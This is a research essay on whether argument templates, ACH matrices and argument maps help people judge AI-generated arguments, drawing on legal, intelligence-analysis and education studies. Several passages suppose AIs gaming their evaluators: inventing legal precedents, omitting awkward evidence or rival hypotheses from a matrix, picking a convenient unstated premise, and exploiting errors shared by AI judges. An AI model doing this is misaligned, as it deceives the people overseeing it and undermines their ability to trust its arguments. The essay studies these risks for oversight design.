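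Fines of this size have not stopped the practice. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions from many countries in which a court had dealt with material that an AI had apparently invented. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama wrote that fines were plainly not enough, removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the authorities that license them. Charlotin's database includes only the inventions that somebody caught, so a rising total could mean that lawyers are filing more invented cases or that their opponents have started checking.

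The precedent requirement helped in these cases because citations are easy to check and lawyers have something to lose. A rough calculation shows why both matter. Suppose an advocate wins half the time without a precedent and 70 per cent of the time with an invented one that goes unnoticed. If the court merely ignores the invented precedents it finds, the advocate still wins half of those cases, so inventing one improves the advocate's odds unless the court catches every fake. If getting caught loses the case, inventing one lowers the advocate's odds once the chance of being caught exceeds 29 per cent, since 0.71 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50. A developer training an AI could use the same rule and would need to look up fewer than a third of its precedents, provided that the AI could not tell which ones would be checked.

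Looking up a case shows only that it exists. It is harder to check whether the case supports the argument, and an AI that has learned not to invent cases can still cite a real but irrelevant one. Opposing lawyers have always had to read the cited cases for this reason.

### What does not carry over to AI judges

A complaint that meets the pleading requirements only gets the plaintiff into discovery, and the court examines the evidence later. An AI's argument often goes to a reader who decides immediately, so a lenient rule does more harm than it does in court. For the same reason, that reader cannot assume, as the court does with a complaint, that the stated facts are true.

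Suing is also slow and costs money, so lawyers turn away many bad cases before a judge sees them. An AI can produce another argument for almost nothing, and if it has been assigned a side, it cannot turn the case away. If it can choose its own answer, training could push it towards claims for which the required parts are easy to supply, much as the 1995 Act pushed lawyers towards companies that had already corrected their accounts.

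How little plaintiffs in Nebraska changed what they filed is therefore a poor guide to how an AI would respond to a new template. A lawyer might see a few rulings a year on whether a complaint was good enough, while a model in training learns from thousands of verdicts. However, AI researchers can avoid the problem Gelbach couldn't solve. They can assign the claims themselves, so no case is missing because someone decided not to file it.

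## Whether structured methods make intelligence analysts more accurate

Intelligence analysts, like lawyers drafting a complaint, follow rules about what to set out, but their job is to find out what is true rather than to win. Research on them therefore shows how such rules affect people who aren't trying to game them. Most of this research measures whether the rules help the analysts themselves, not the officials who read their work.

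Structured analytic techniques are intelligence agencies' set procedures for laying out hypotheses, evidence and assumptions. They were optional for American analysts until after the September 11 attacks and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which reviewers blamed partly on analysts' biases. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a 2004 law made the techniques mandatory in American intelligence work, and most training courses now teach them. Britain and other countries made similar reforms.

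American analysts also have to meet written standards. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, lists some of them. A finished paper should describe how reliable its sources are, separate assumptions from judgements, argue logically and state how confident the analysts are. Structured techniques are supposed to help analysts meet these standards. But many analysts find the techniques too slow for urgent work, and about a third of 80 analysts surveyed at one American agency said they never used them.

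The agencies did little testing before they adopted the techniques. The case for them was that people make known mistakes, and a procedure designed to prevent a mistake probably prevents it. The agencies worried most about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

### A matrix of hypotheses

Richards Heuer of the CIA designed the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to counter this bias. It has eight steps.

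1. List all the hypotheses that could explain the facts.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
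6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

Here is how an analyst might apply the method to the town where burglaries fell after it installed brighter street lights. The last two items of evidence are new, and all the ratings are invented.

| Evidence | The lights prevented burglaries | Burglary fell across the whole region | Victims stopped reporting burglaries |
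|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded burglaries fell by a third | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| They fell as much in neighbouring towns with old lights | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Insurance claims for burglary also fell by a third | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| An arrested burglar says he avoids bright streets | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The first row fits every hypothesis equally well, so the analyst removes it at step 4. Removing it is already useful because the fall in recorded burglaries was the main support for the claim about the lights. The regional explanation then ranks first.

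The total excludes positive ratings. Heuer borrowed this rule from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few claims about what a particular government is doing can be refuted that easily. In their example, a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although four of the five items of evidence strongly support the first.

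The ratings are also vague enough that analysts who read the evidence the same way can reach different answers. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more heavily against hypothesis B, but differ on what deserves a −2. All of them rate the five items at −1, so A gets −5. The first analyst rates each of the other three items at −2, which gives B −6 and puts A ahead. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, and gets a tie. The third is reluctant to use −2 and rates all three at −1, so B gets −3 and comes out ahead.

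### Listing the assumptions

The technique closest to naming a weakest link is the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgement and question each one. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper built around such a check, in which analysts examined four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each assumption, they gave the evidence for and against it, noted what they did not know, considered what would follow if it was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they stated how confident they were in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it.

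This is more demanding than asking for one weak link. An assumption is dangerous if it is both doubtful and important, and the appendix had separate ratings for each. In the street light case, an analyst might rate "victims report burglaries as often as before" as fairly safe and fairly unimportant, since a small change in reporting would barely alter the result. The assumption that burglary would otherwise have stayed at 90 a year would be rated more doubtful and more important. An AI could still leave out the second assumption, but to present the first as the argument's most serious weakness, it would have to give it a rating that a reader could dispute.

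Analysts can easily satisfy a weaker version of the check by just listing their assumptions. Many papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior American officials, list key assumptions near the beginning but offer no alternative hypotheses. Artner and colleagues thought one of the council's memos rested on a crucial assumption that was open to challenge, and that weighing the evidence for and against it would have helped. But they found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques, including this one, prevent the errors they target.

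Artner and colleagues cite studies of a related technique, devil's advocacy, in which someone deliberately argues against the favoured view. The technique did not reliably make people re-examine their assumptions, and it sometimes made them more confident in what they already believed. People may feel that a view has passed a test once somebody has argued against it, even if the argument was weak.

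### Four tribes and fifty analysts

Early tests of structured techniques gave mixed results in two experiments on weighing hypotheses summarised by RAND. In a study published in 2000, Robert Folker had analysts at American military intelligence centres use a structured method of testing hypotheses. It made them much more accurate on one problem and had little effect on another. In 2004, Brant Cheikes and colleagues at the Mitre Corporation found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only in people who had never worked in intelligence, perhaps partly because the professionals showed less bias to begin with. That study had only 24 participants, so neither of its findings is very secure.

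Mandel and colleagues ran a more careful test with 50 British analysts. They assigned half at random to learn ACH and then use it on a problem. The other half had no training in ACH until afterwards and could work on the problem however they liked.

The problem concerned a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the prisoner, such as his language and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each trait was in each tribe. They had to estimate the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the right answers with Bayes' theorem, treating the 12 facts as independent.

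The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11. A large benefit on this problem is therefore unlikely. Neither group did well, since an analyst who gave each tribe a 25 per cent chance would have been off by only 13.5 points.

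Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, since the prisoner had to belong to exactly one tribe. The totals averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other group. This difference could also be due to chance.

ACH did help analysts judge which clues were useful. When the analysts rated the clues afterwards, the ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the clues well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly. They had learned to recognise good evidence but not how to combine it. A judge reading a templated argument could likewise spot a weak precedent and still not know how far to lower the estimate.

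Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same 50 analysts' written work to see what they had done.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the clues told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on its assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
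| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals in the second column vary because some untrained analysts wrote too little to assess. The technique changed what analysts did, mostly in the way its designer intended (first three rows), but this made almost no difference to whether they got the answer right (last row).

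### What the matrix left out

The row about the sizes of the tribes probably matters most. The Conda were the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent. They made up 30 per cent of the population, while another tribe, the Acanda, made up only 5 per cent. The 12 clues alone slightly favour the Acanda, so someone who weighed every clue perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would have given the Acanda 36 per cent and the Conda 33, and chosen the wrong tribe.

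ACH includes no step for such base rates, and only three of the 25 analysts who used it took them into account, compared with more than half of those who didn't use it. A template could do similar harm if it drew attention away from whatever it didn't require. One that required only a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link would let the AI leave out how often claims of that kind turn out to be true.

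The comparison put ACH at some disadvantage because the researchers chose a problem with very unequal base rates. Defenders of the technique could also object that real analysts seldom get exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that they would expect ACH to do better on a neat problem than on a messy one, which is plausible, but their study did not test it.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vaguer evidence. Their participants were 227 Canadian graduates instead of analysts. They considered six suspects in graffiti cases, each either a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect they had a background check, which might say that he was "likely" a street artist, and claims from two informants with official grades for reliability. The participants had earlier assigned their own numbers to these words and grades.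 There were no right answers, so the researchers could measure only whether people's judgements were consistent.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not improve results on any of the study's measures. With or without ACH, people gave the two possibilities probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, and their estimates were about 31 points away from what their own earlier numbers implied. The cases also came in pairs that were identical except that the two possibilities were swapped. Within a pair, the answers of people who used ACH differed by 22 points, compared with 18 points for the rest, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

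Filling in the matrix also led participants to give weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought an informant was as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should have had no effect. In the matrices, it had about a third of the effect of a claim from a perfectly reliable informant. Participants seem to have rated the evidence by what the informant claimed and paid too little attention to the informant's reliability.

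### Skipped steps and repeated evidence

One of several explanations critics give for why ACH improves accuracy so little is that analysts don't really follow it. Only five of the 25 British analysts followed the rule to count only inconsistent evidence. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which goes against their training but makes more sense. Only one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence. Even the British defence ministry's handbook departs from the method by having analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores.

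Nine of the 25 came to a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. They may have lost track of the arithmetic, or completed the matrix because they had to and then gone with their own opinion. Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once they become "box-checking exercises". In an experiment on a legal case, Enide Maegherman and colleagues trained law students in ACH, but only about a third reported using the matrix.

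Another explanation is that a matrix with one row per item makes every item look independent. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin in which two clues always went together, so the second added nothing. People who used ACH tended to rate the two clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency, perhaps because people saw that the rows matched and copied their ratings. Counting the same evidence twice makes a judge too confident, as it does when parts of a template overlap.

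The layout of the matrix may also be part of the problem. In a 2024 study, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Some saw the standard matrix, some saw one with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, and some read the same information as paragraphs. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence, the bias ACH is meant to prevent. The standard matrix showed no such advantage. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next.

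Professional analysts may not need much protection from this bias. The same research included 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, who had a standard matrix but no instructions to follow ACH. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone. Another 15 per cent, or nine people, relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires. Only a third of those nine changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with nearly all of those who weighed both sides. Because the group was so small, this only hints that Heuer's rule can make analysts worse.

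### What improved accuracy

Mandel and colleagues got much better estimates about the tribes by doing arithmetic on the analysts' answers. First they adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Then they averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which cut it to 9. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of this second gain.

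Some of the improvement had nothing to do with the analysts' knowledge. Random numbers also get closer to the truth after the same treatment, because averaging enough of them gives each tribe about 25 per cent. That answer is off by 13.5 points, so only the further drop to 9 points reflects what the analysts knew. Averaging more analysts' estimates also improved the ranking of the tribes, which is evidence of knowledge because averaging random numbers could not do this.

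Similar methods have worked on real forecasts. Mandel and Alan Barnes found that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious, and that making the probabilities more extreme corrected much of this. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner studied a classified prediction market in which American analysts bet on future events and could see the combined estimate. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had made about the same events in the usual way.

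These methods don't depend on how an argument is set out. A designer could apply them to AI judges by averaging several judges' verdicts. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. A model in training can learn to exploit the errors they share, much as Kenton and colleagues' baseline model fooled a judge that voted eight times.

Other researchers have tried to make the structure more useful. Pradeep Murukannaiah and colleagues added standard patterns of argument to ACH, each with critical questions that the user had to consider, which makes it more like an argument template. In a test on 20 students, those who used this version stated their assumptions more explicitly and searched more thoroughly than those who used plain ACH, but Dhami and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this makes anyone more accurate. Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues instead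 loosened the structure in a web application that includes parts of ACH and gives analysts some freedom in how they use them.

### Letting readers see the reasoning

Defenders of the techniques reply that accuracy was never the only goal. When analysts write down their hypotheses, evidence and assumptions, readers can see how they reached their conclusion, and colleagues can find exactly where they disagree. This defence is especially relevant to argument templates, which exist to help the reader.

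Artner and colleagues looked for benefits of structured techniques in 63 papers from American intelligence agencies. Only 18 showed signs of using one. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. The 18 were also somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at arguing logically.

This is weak evidence, as the report makes clear. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, and they did not check whether any of the conclusions turned out to be right. Analysts also chose when to use the techniques, and may have done so when they had more time or a suitable question. Artner and colleagues found that some of the structured papers left their key assumptions or the logic behind the technique unclear. In one set of papers, most of those that described alternative futures did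 not explain where the alternatives had come from.

The mismatches between matrix and conclusion are a more serious problem for this defence. A reader of those nine British analysts' matrices would have seen reasoning that did not lead to their conclusions. Similarly, an AI might write a mechanism and a precedent only because the template requires them. The reader could then find a flaw in both without challenging the AI's real reason for the claim.

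### Twelve techniques for language models

In *Before the Action* (July 2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues tested similar techniques on 15 language models. They collected 988 cases from science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations, and rewrote each one to remove the experts' conclusion. Each model then proposed hypotheses worth investigating, once in a single pass and once with a library of 12 techniques taken largely from intelligence work, including ACH, an assumptions check and devil's advocacy. The model chose which techniques to use and in what order.

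Another model compared the sets of hypotheses in pairs and rated each one, with about 345 points between the best and worst. Its criteria included how well the facts supported the hypotheses and how many distinct possibilities they covered. Its rankings closely matched those of human experts, at least overall.

The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered the ratings of six. The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out, and a model's performance without the techniques did not predict whether they would help. Averaging the published ratings separately for the scientific and investigative cases shows a clearer pattern.

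| Model | Change overall | Change on scientific cases | Change on finance, computing and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +27 | +10 | +42 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |

With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models did better on the investigative cases, but 12 did worse on the scientific ones. This may be because the two kinds of case required different answers. In an investigative case, the models could propose as many hypotheses as the facts supported, and techniques that generate alternatives help with that. A scientific case called for one hypothesis, so the models had to discard most of the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models produced rich intermediate analyses and then reduced them to an overly narrow answer.

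The gain on investigative cases was a wider range of possibilities, similar to what Artner and colleagues saw in the intelligence papers. Neither study shows that the wider range contained the truth more often. The judging model assessed how good the hypotheses were as starting points, and nobody scored them against what had happened. The models also did more work when they used the techniques, which may explain some of the gains. All 15 models now have stronger successors, which might use the techniques differently.

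### When the analyst wants to win

The analysts, students and models in these experiments had no side to defend and little chance to cheat. Mandel and colleagues gave everyone the same four tribes and 12 clues, so nobody could leave out an awkward hypothesis. Outside the laboratory, analysts using ACH start by listing the hypotheses and then the evidence themselves, and Dhami and colleagues note that the method does not make clear how to choose the hypotheses.

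The matrix for the street lights shows how much the result depends on those lists. If an AI arguing for the lights leaves out the row about neighbouring towns, the totals become 0 for the lights, −1 for the regional explanation and −2 for the change in reporting. If it keeps that row but leaves out the regional explanation, the lights still win, with −2 against −3 for the change in reporting. In both cases the AI has completed every step, and the remaining ratings are as fair as before. A reader could catch the omission only by thinking of the missing row or column, and the matrix was supposed to spare the reader that work.

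A designer could have the judge or an opposing AI name the rival hypotheses and add evidence before the first AI fills in any ratings, so that it doesn't control the lists. None of these experiments tested ACH in that form.

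## Whether people judge arguments better when the structure is laid out

Intelligence analysts fill in a matrix mainly to improve their own thinking. An argument map can do that too, but it can also show a reader how someone else's argument fits together. It is a diagram in which every claim has its own box, and lines show which claims support or attack which. An AI might argue that the new street lights cut burglary by a third because burglary fell by a third after the town installed them. As an indented list, the map of that argument looks like this, with square brackets around claims that the AI left unstated:

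- Conclusion: The new lights cut burglary by a third.
  - Reason: Burglary fell by a third after the town installed the lights. [Nothing else cut burglary at that time.]
    - Objection to the claim in brackets: Burglary also fell by a third in neighbouring towns that kept their old lights. [Whatever cut it there was at work here too.]

The argument depends on the claim that nothing else cut burglary. When that claim is written in its own box, a reader can see that the figures from the neighbouring towns are evidence against it.

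Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* gives two rules for finding such gaps, both from his colleague Neil Thomason. Every meaningful term in the conclusion must appear in each reason for it, and every term in a premise must appear again in another premise or in the conclusion. In the example, the word "cut" is in the conclusion but not in the statement that burglary fell, so the mapper has to add a premise about what cut burglary. Twardy thinks any 12-year-old could check a map this way. Yet his university students often left out the premise the argument most depended on, probably because they assumed it without noticing.

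His students' most common mistake was to draw two claims that need each other as separate reasons, which implies that if one fails, the other still supports the conclusion. A template with headings for a mechanism, a precedent and a weakest link doesn't show whether the mechanism and the precedent need each other. If the precedent turns out to be false, the judge can't tell from the headings whether the mechanism still supports the conclusion.

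An argument can also pass both of Thomason's rules and still be bad. Twardy's favourite example is that nothing is better than a thick juicy steak, and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than a thick juicy steak. All the terms are in the right places, but "nothing" changes meaning between the first premise and the second.

People often confuse three claims about argument maps: that drawing them trains people to reason, that reading one helps people understand an argument, and that reading one helps people reject a bad argument. For templates, the third claim matters most, because a judge of AI arguments usually reads a finished argument and has had no training in mapping. There is much less evidence on whether maps help readers reject bad arguments than on whether drawing them trains reasoning.

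### What students gain from drawing maps

In the late 1990s a group at the University of Melbourne began teaching critical thinking mainly through argument mapping. Students spent most of a semester using software to map other people's arguments, and took a multiple-choice reasoning test at the start and end. Their scores typically rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move an average student above nearly four-fifths of the class's starting scores.

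Twardy taught at nearby Monash University, where the philosophers were sceptical. He suspected that much of the gain came from the enthusiasm of Tim van Gelder, who had developed the method and the software and had been the course's only lecturer. So Twardy, who had little teaching experience, took over the lectures for a class of about 135. The students still gained 0.72 standard deviations, even though Twardy thought he had taught the first half of the course poorly. This partly answers the objection that the method works only for its inventor, but van Gelder taught two of the nine discussion groups and kept developing the course materials.

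Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, combined 52 studies of how much undergraduates improve on such tests in one semester.

| Type of course | Results combined | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking with any mapping, including those seven | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
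| Critical thinking without mapping, in philosophy departments | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in other departments | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Other philosophy courses | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects, with no teaching of critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

Students on the mapping courses gained about twice as much as those on other critical thinking courses. But van Gelder had the idea for this analysis and supervised the thesis, and his team had already collected many of the studies. The table also compares classes at different universities, and these may have differed in much more than their use of maps. At Melbourne, for example, the better of a student's two test scores counted for 5 per cent of the course mark. Students elsewhere may have had less reason to try hard on the second test, which would have made their gains look smaller.

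A later summary, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), gives similar figures. The average gain was about 0.7 in 26 before-and-after studies, and 0.85 in the 15 with the most intensive mapping. Van Gelder concedes that nobody had run a large randomised trial of a mapping course.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compares students who took a seminar on argument mapping with students who did not. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton spent 12 weeks mapping arguments from philosophy papers. They were tested before and after with logical reasoning questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. They answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the 56 students in the comparison group answered 0.5 more. The difference in improvement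 was 0.71 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. But the seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

The seminar students also wrote better essays. A marker who did not know who had taken the seminar scored 15 essays by seminar students 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 essays from a lecture course on the same topic. With so few essays, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

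### Maps or practice

The students in all these courses had chosen to take them, and people who sign up for a demanding reasoning course may be unusually keen to improve. Cullen and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting a comparison group made up mainly of students who had wanted to take the seminar but could not get a place. But they could not assign places at random, so the keenest applicants may have been the ones who got in.

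A more serious problem is that the seminar included much more than argument maps. Three instructors helped each class of 15. The students spent five and a half hours a week on exercises and received individual comments on their work, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their study how much of the improvement came from the maps.

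Practice and feedback can produce large gains without argument maps. Twardy cites a survey of 62 introductory physics courses in which students gained 2.18 standard deviations from interactive teaching and 0.88 from traditional teaching. He still suspects mapping is the key to the Melbourne results, because plenty of other critical thinking courses include practice, but he admits he could be wrong.

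Van Gelder has complained online that when other teachers tried to repeat the Melbourne results, they kept the maps but left out most of the practice. He thinks practice matters more than the maps, and predicts that students who do very little of it will gain very little. The complaint is fair, since a trial that omits half of a method doesn't test it. But he also concedes that maps do little by themselves, and a defender could use his argument to explain away almost any weak result. To find out what maps add, a researcher would need to compare a class using maps with a class using prose, with both spending the same number of hours on the same arguments and getting the same amount of feedback.

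Such trials are still scarce. *Charting the field (2025)* reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually means the researchers did not assign students to groups at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies also measured success in different ways, and the choice of test can greatly affect the size of the measured gain. Cullen and colleagues mention recent research in which students took both the test used at Melbourne and the law-school questions, and gained only a third as much on the law-school questions.

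Even if a good trial showed that mapping trains people to reason, the benefit would go to whoever draws the map, not to a judge who receives a finished one from an AI. Few judges would want to draw their own, because Twardy estimates that properly mapping a two-paragraph argument takes half an hour or more. His students couldn't even agree on the conclusion of a two-sentence letter to a newspaper. The letter asked whether Isaac Asimov was a Martian, to mock the theory that Shakespeare was Italian because he set so many plays in Italy.

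### Remembering an argument and understanding it

In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) gave 131 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a ready-made map. The students then had to recall the reasons and objections that went with particular claims. Those who had studied the map scored about two points higher on a 28-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation.

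Students who read the argument as a map did not understand it any better than those who read it as text. When asked whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the conclusion, map readers got 6.6 right on average and text readers 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would have got about six right. This is surprising, because the map marked which statements were reasons and which were objections. Map readers may have looked only at the label on each box. An objection to an objection supports the conclusion, but a reader has to follow the lines upwards to see that.

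The improvement in memory did not last long either. In a second experiment, 286 students studied an argument about whether aggression has biological causes. Map readers recalled more than text readers by 3.1 points out of 24 when the argument had 30 statements, and by 1.2 points when it had 50. Among the 199 students who came back a week later, map readers had no statistically significant advantage.

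In a third experiment, 136 students read a text and then either filled in 12 gaps in a map or an indented outline, or wrote a summary on a blank page. Average recall scores out of 24 were 9.4 for the map, 7.8 for the outline and 4.8 for the summary. The difference between the map and the outline was not significant, so Dwyer and colleagues think the hierarchy probably matters more than the boxes and arrows. This is mildly encouraging for templates, whose headings look more like an outline than a map. But remembering a false argument better doesn't necessarily make a judge more likely to see that it is false.

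### Catching errors in an AI's reasoning

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people catch mistakes. They randomly assigned 125 people to see solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Each person judged whether each of ten solutions was correct and tried to identify the faulty step in any that was not.

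| Display | Error detection rate | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step, with highlights and a summary | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Graph of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph did best, beating ordinary text by 12 points, but improving the text alone produced a gain of 7 points. Like the improved text, the graph had highlights and a summary, so its boxes and lines may account for only the other 5 points.

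Of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection, 450 contained a planted error, so someone who simply became more suspicious would catch more errors and see few correct solutions to reject by mistake. Asking for the faulty step partly guards against this, because suspicion alone would seldom lead someone to the right one out of four to seven. A bigger limitation is that the errors were things like a wrong calculation or a missing step in a school maths problem, and nobody had tried to make them persuasive.

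Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, came closer to testing a map of an AI's argument. They had 204 people answer reasoning questions with help from an AI, whose explanation appeared either as text or as an argument map. Each box in the map held a short label, and pointing at it showed the full wording. On verbal questions, the maps made people better at matching their trust in the AI to whether it was right, but on visual questions the maps made them worse at this. The benefit on verbal questions was larger for hard questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking.

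On both verbal and visual questions, people preferred the format that helped them less. They rated maps as more tiring and less satisfying than text on verbal questions, but more engaging and helpful on visual ones. A developer who chose a format by asking users, or trained a model on their ratings, could therefore end up with the format that leads to worse decisions.

Wang and colleagues' software first organised every explanation as a map and then produced the text from the map. Both groups therefore read the same argument, which made the test of the display fair. But even the people who read text got an argument that the AI had already sorted into premises, objections and a conclusion, so the experiment can't show what happens when a rule makes an AI include something it would otherwise have left out.

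*When the Chain Breaks (2026)* describes a third project, ReasonDiag, which lays out long stretches of AI reasoning visually to help people find faulty steps. In interviews with 16 people, the researchers found that it helped users locate errors and trace their causes more than plain text did. The tool also looks for errors automatically, using logic and fact-checking, so the layout may account for little of the benefit.

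There is some evidence that people catch more mistakes when an AI's reasoning is laid out, at least in verbal questions and school maths. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps them reject a false claim from an AI trained to persuade them.

### Who fills in the brackets

Outside puzzles and maths, the most relevant work is GroundWork, software from Vink and colleagues that sorts documents into Toulmin's six parts. In one worked example, a researcher wants to know whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The software finds 16 pieces of evidence in favour and four against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, so the case for the drug depends on the unstated premise that what works in mice will work in people. GroundWork gives this premise its own box and marks it as inferred. In a clinical trial, 27.7 per cent of patients responded to one such drug combined with an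 existing treatment, compared with 36.0 per cent for the existing treatment alone.

In another example, a lawyer sets aside everything that came from one official report, and a claim loses half its support. These examples show how a map could expose a weak argument, but the software's developers wrote them.

The developers showed GroundWork to four professionals, who had mixed reactions. The business executive liked being able to accept or question statements one at a time. The consultant worried about handing over the work of sorting through documents, because that was how the consultant came to understand them. The lawyer wanted to play around freely with an argument instead of following a rigid scheme. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent structure is not evidence of sound reasoning.

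GroundWork leaves the final decision to a person, but an AI that has to map its own argument could choose its own unstated premise. In the street light example, it could write "Better lighting cuts burglary" in the brackets instead of "Nothing else cut burglary at that time". That premise would account for the word "cut", and the map would still follow Thomason's rules, but the figures from the neighbouring towns would no longer contradict anything in the map.

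Some of Twardy's students did something similar, though perhaps only out of laziness. They learned to play what he calls a game of "Boxes-and-Arrows", adding "maybe this could happen" objections without asking how likely they were. He saw less of this after he raised it in lectures and moved on to more complex arguments.

An opposing AI could fill in the brackets instead. But Twardy also found that people who supply a missing premise for somebody else's argument usually make it too strong. An opponent might write that only street lighting affects burglary, a claim that is easy to refute and that the first AI never needed to make. The first AI would therefore need a chance to object to the wording before the judge relied on it.
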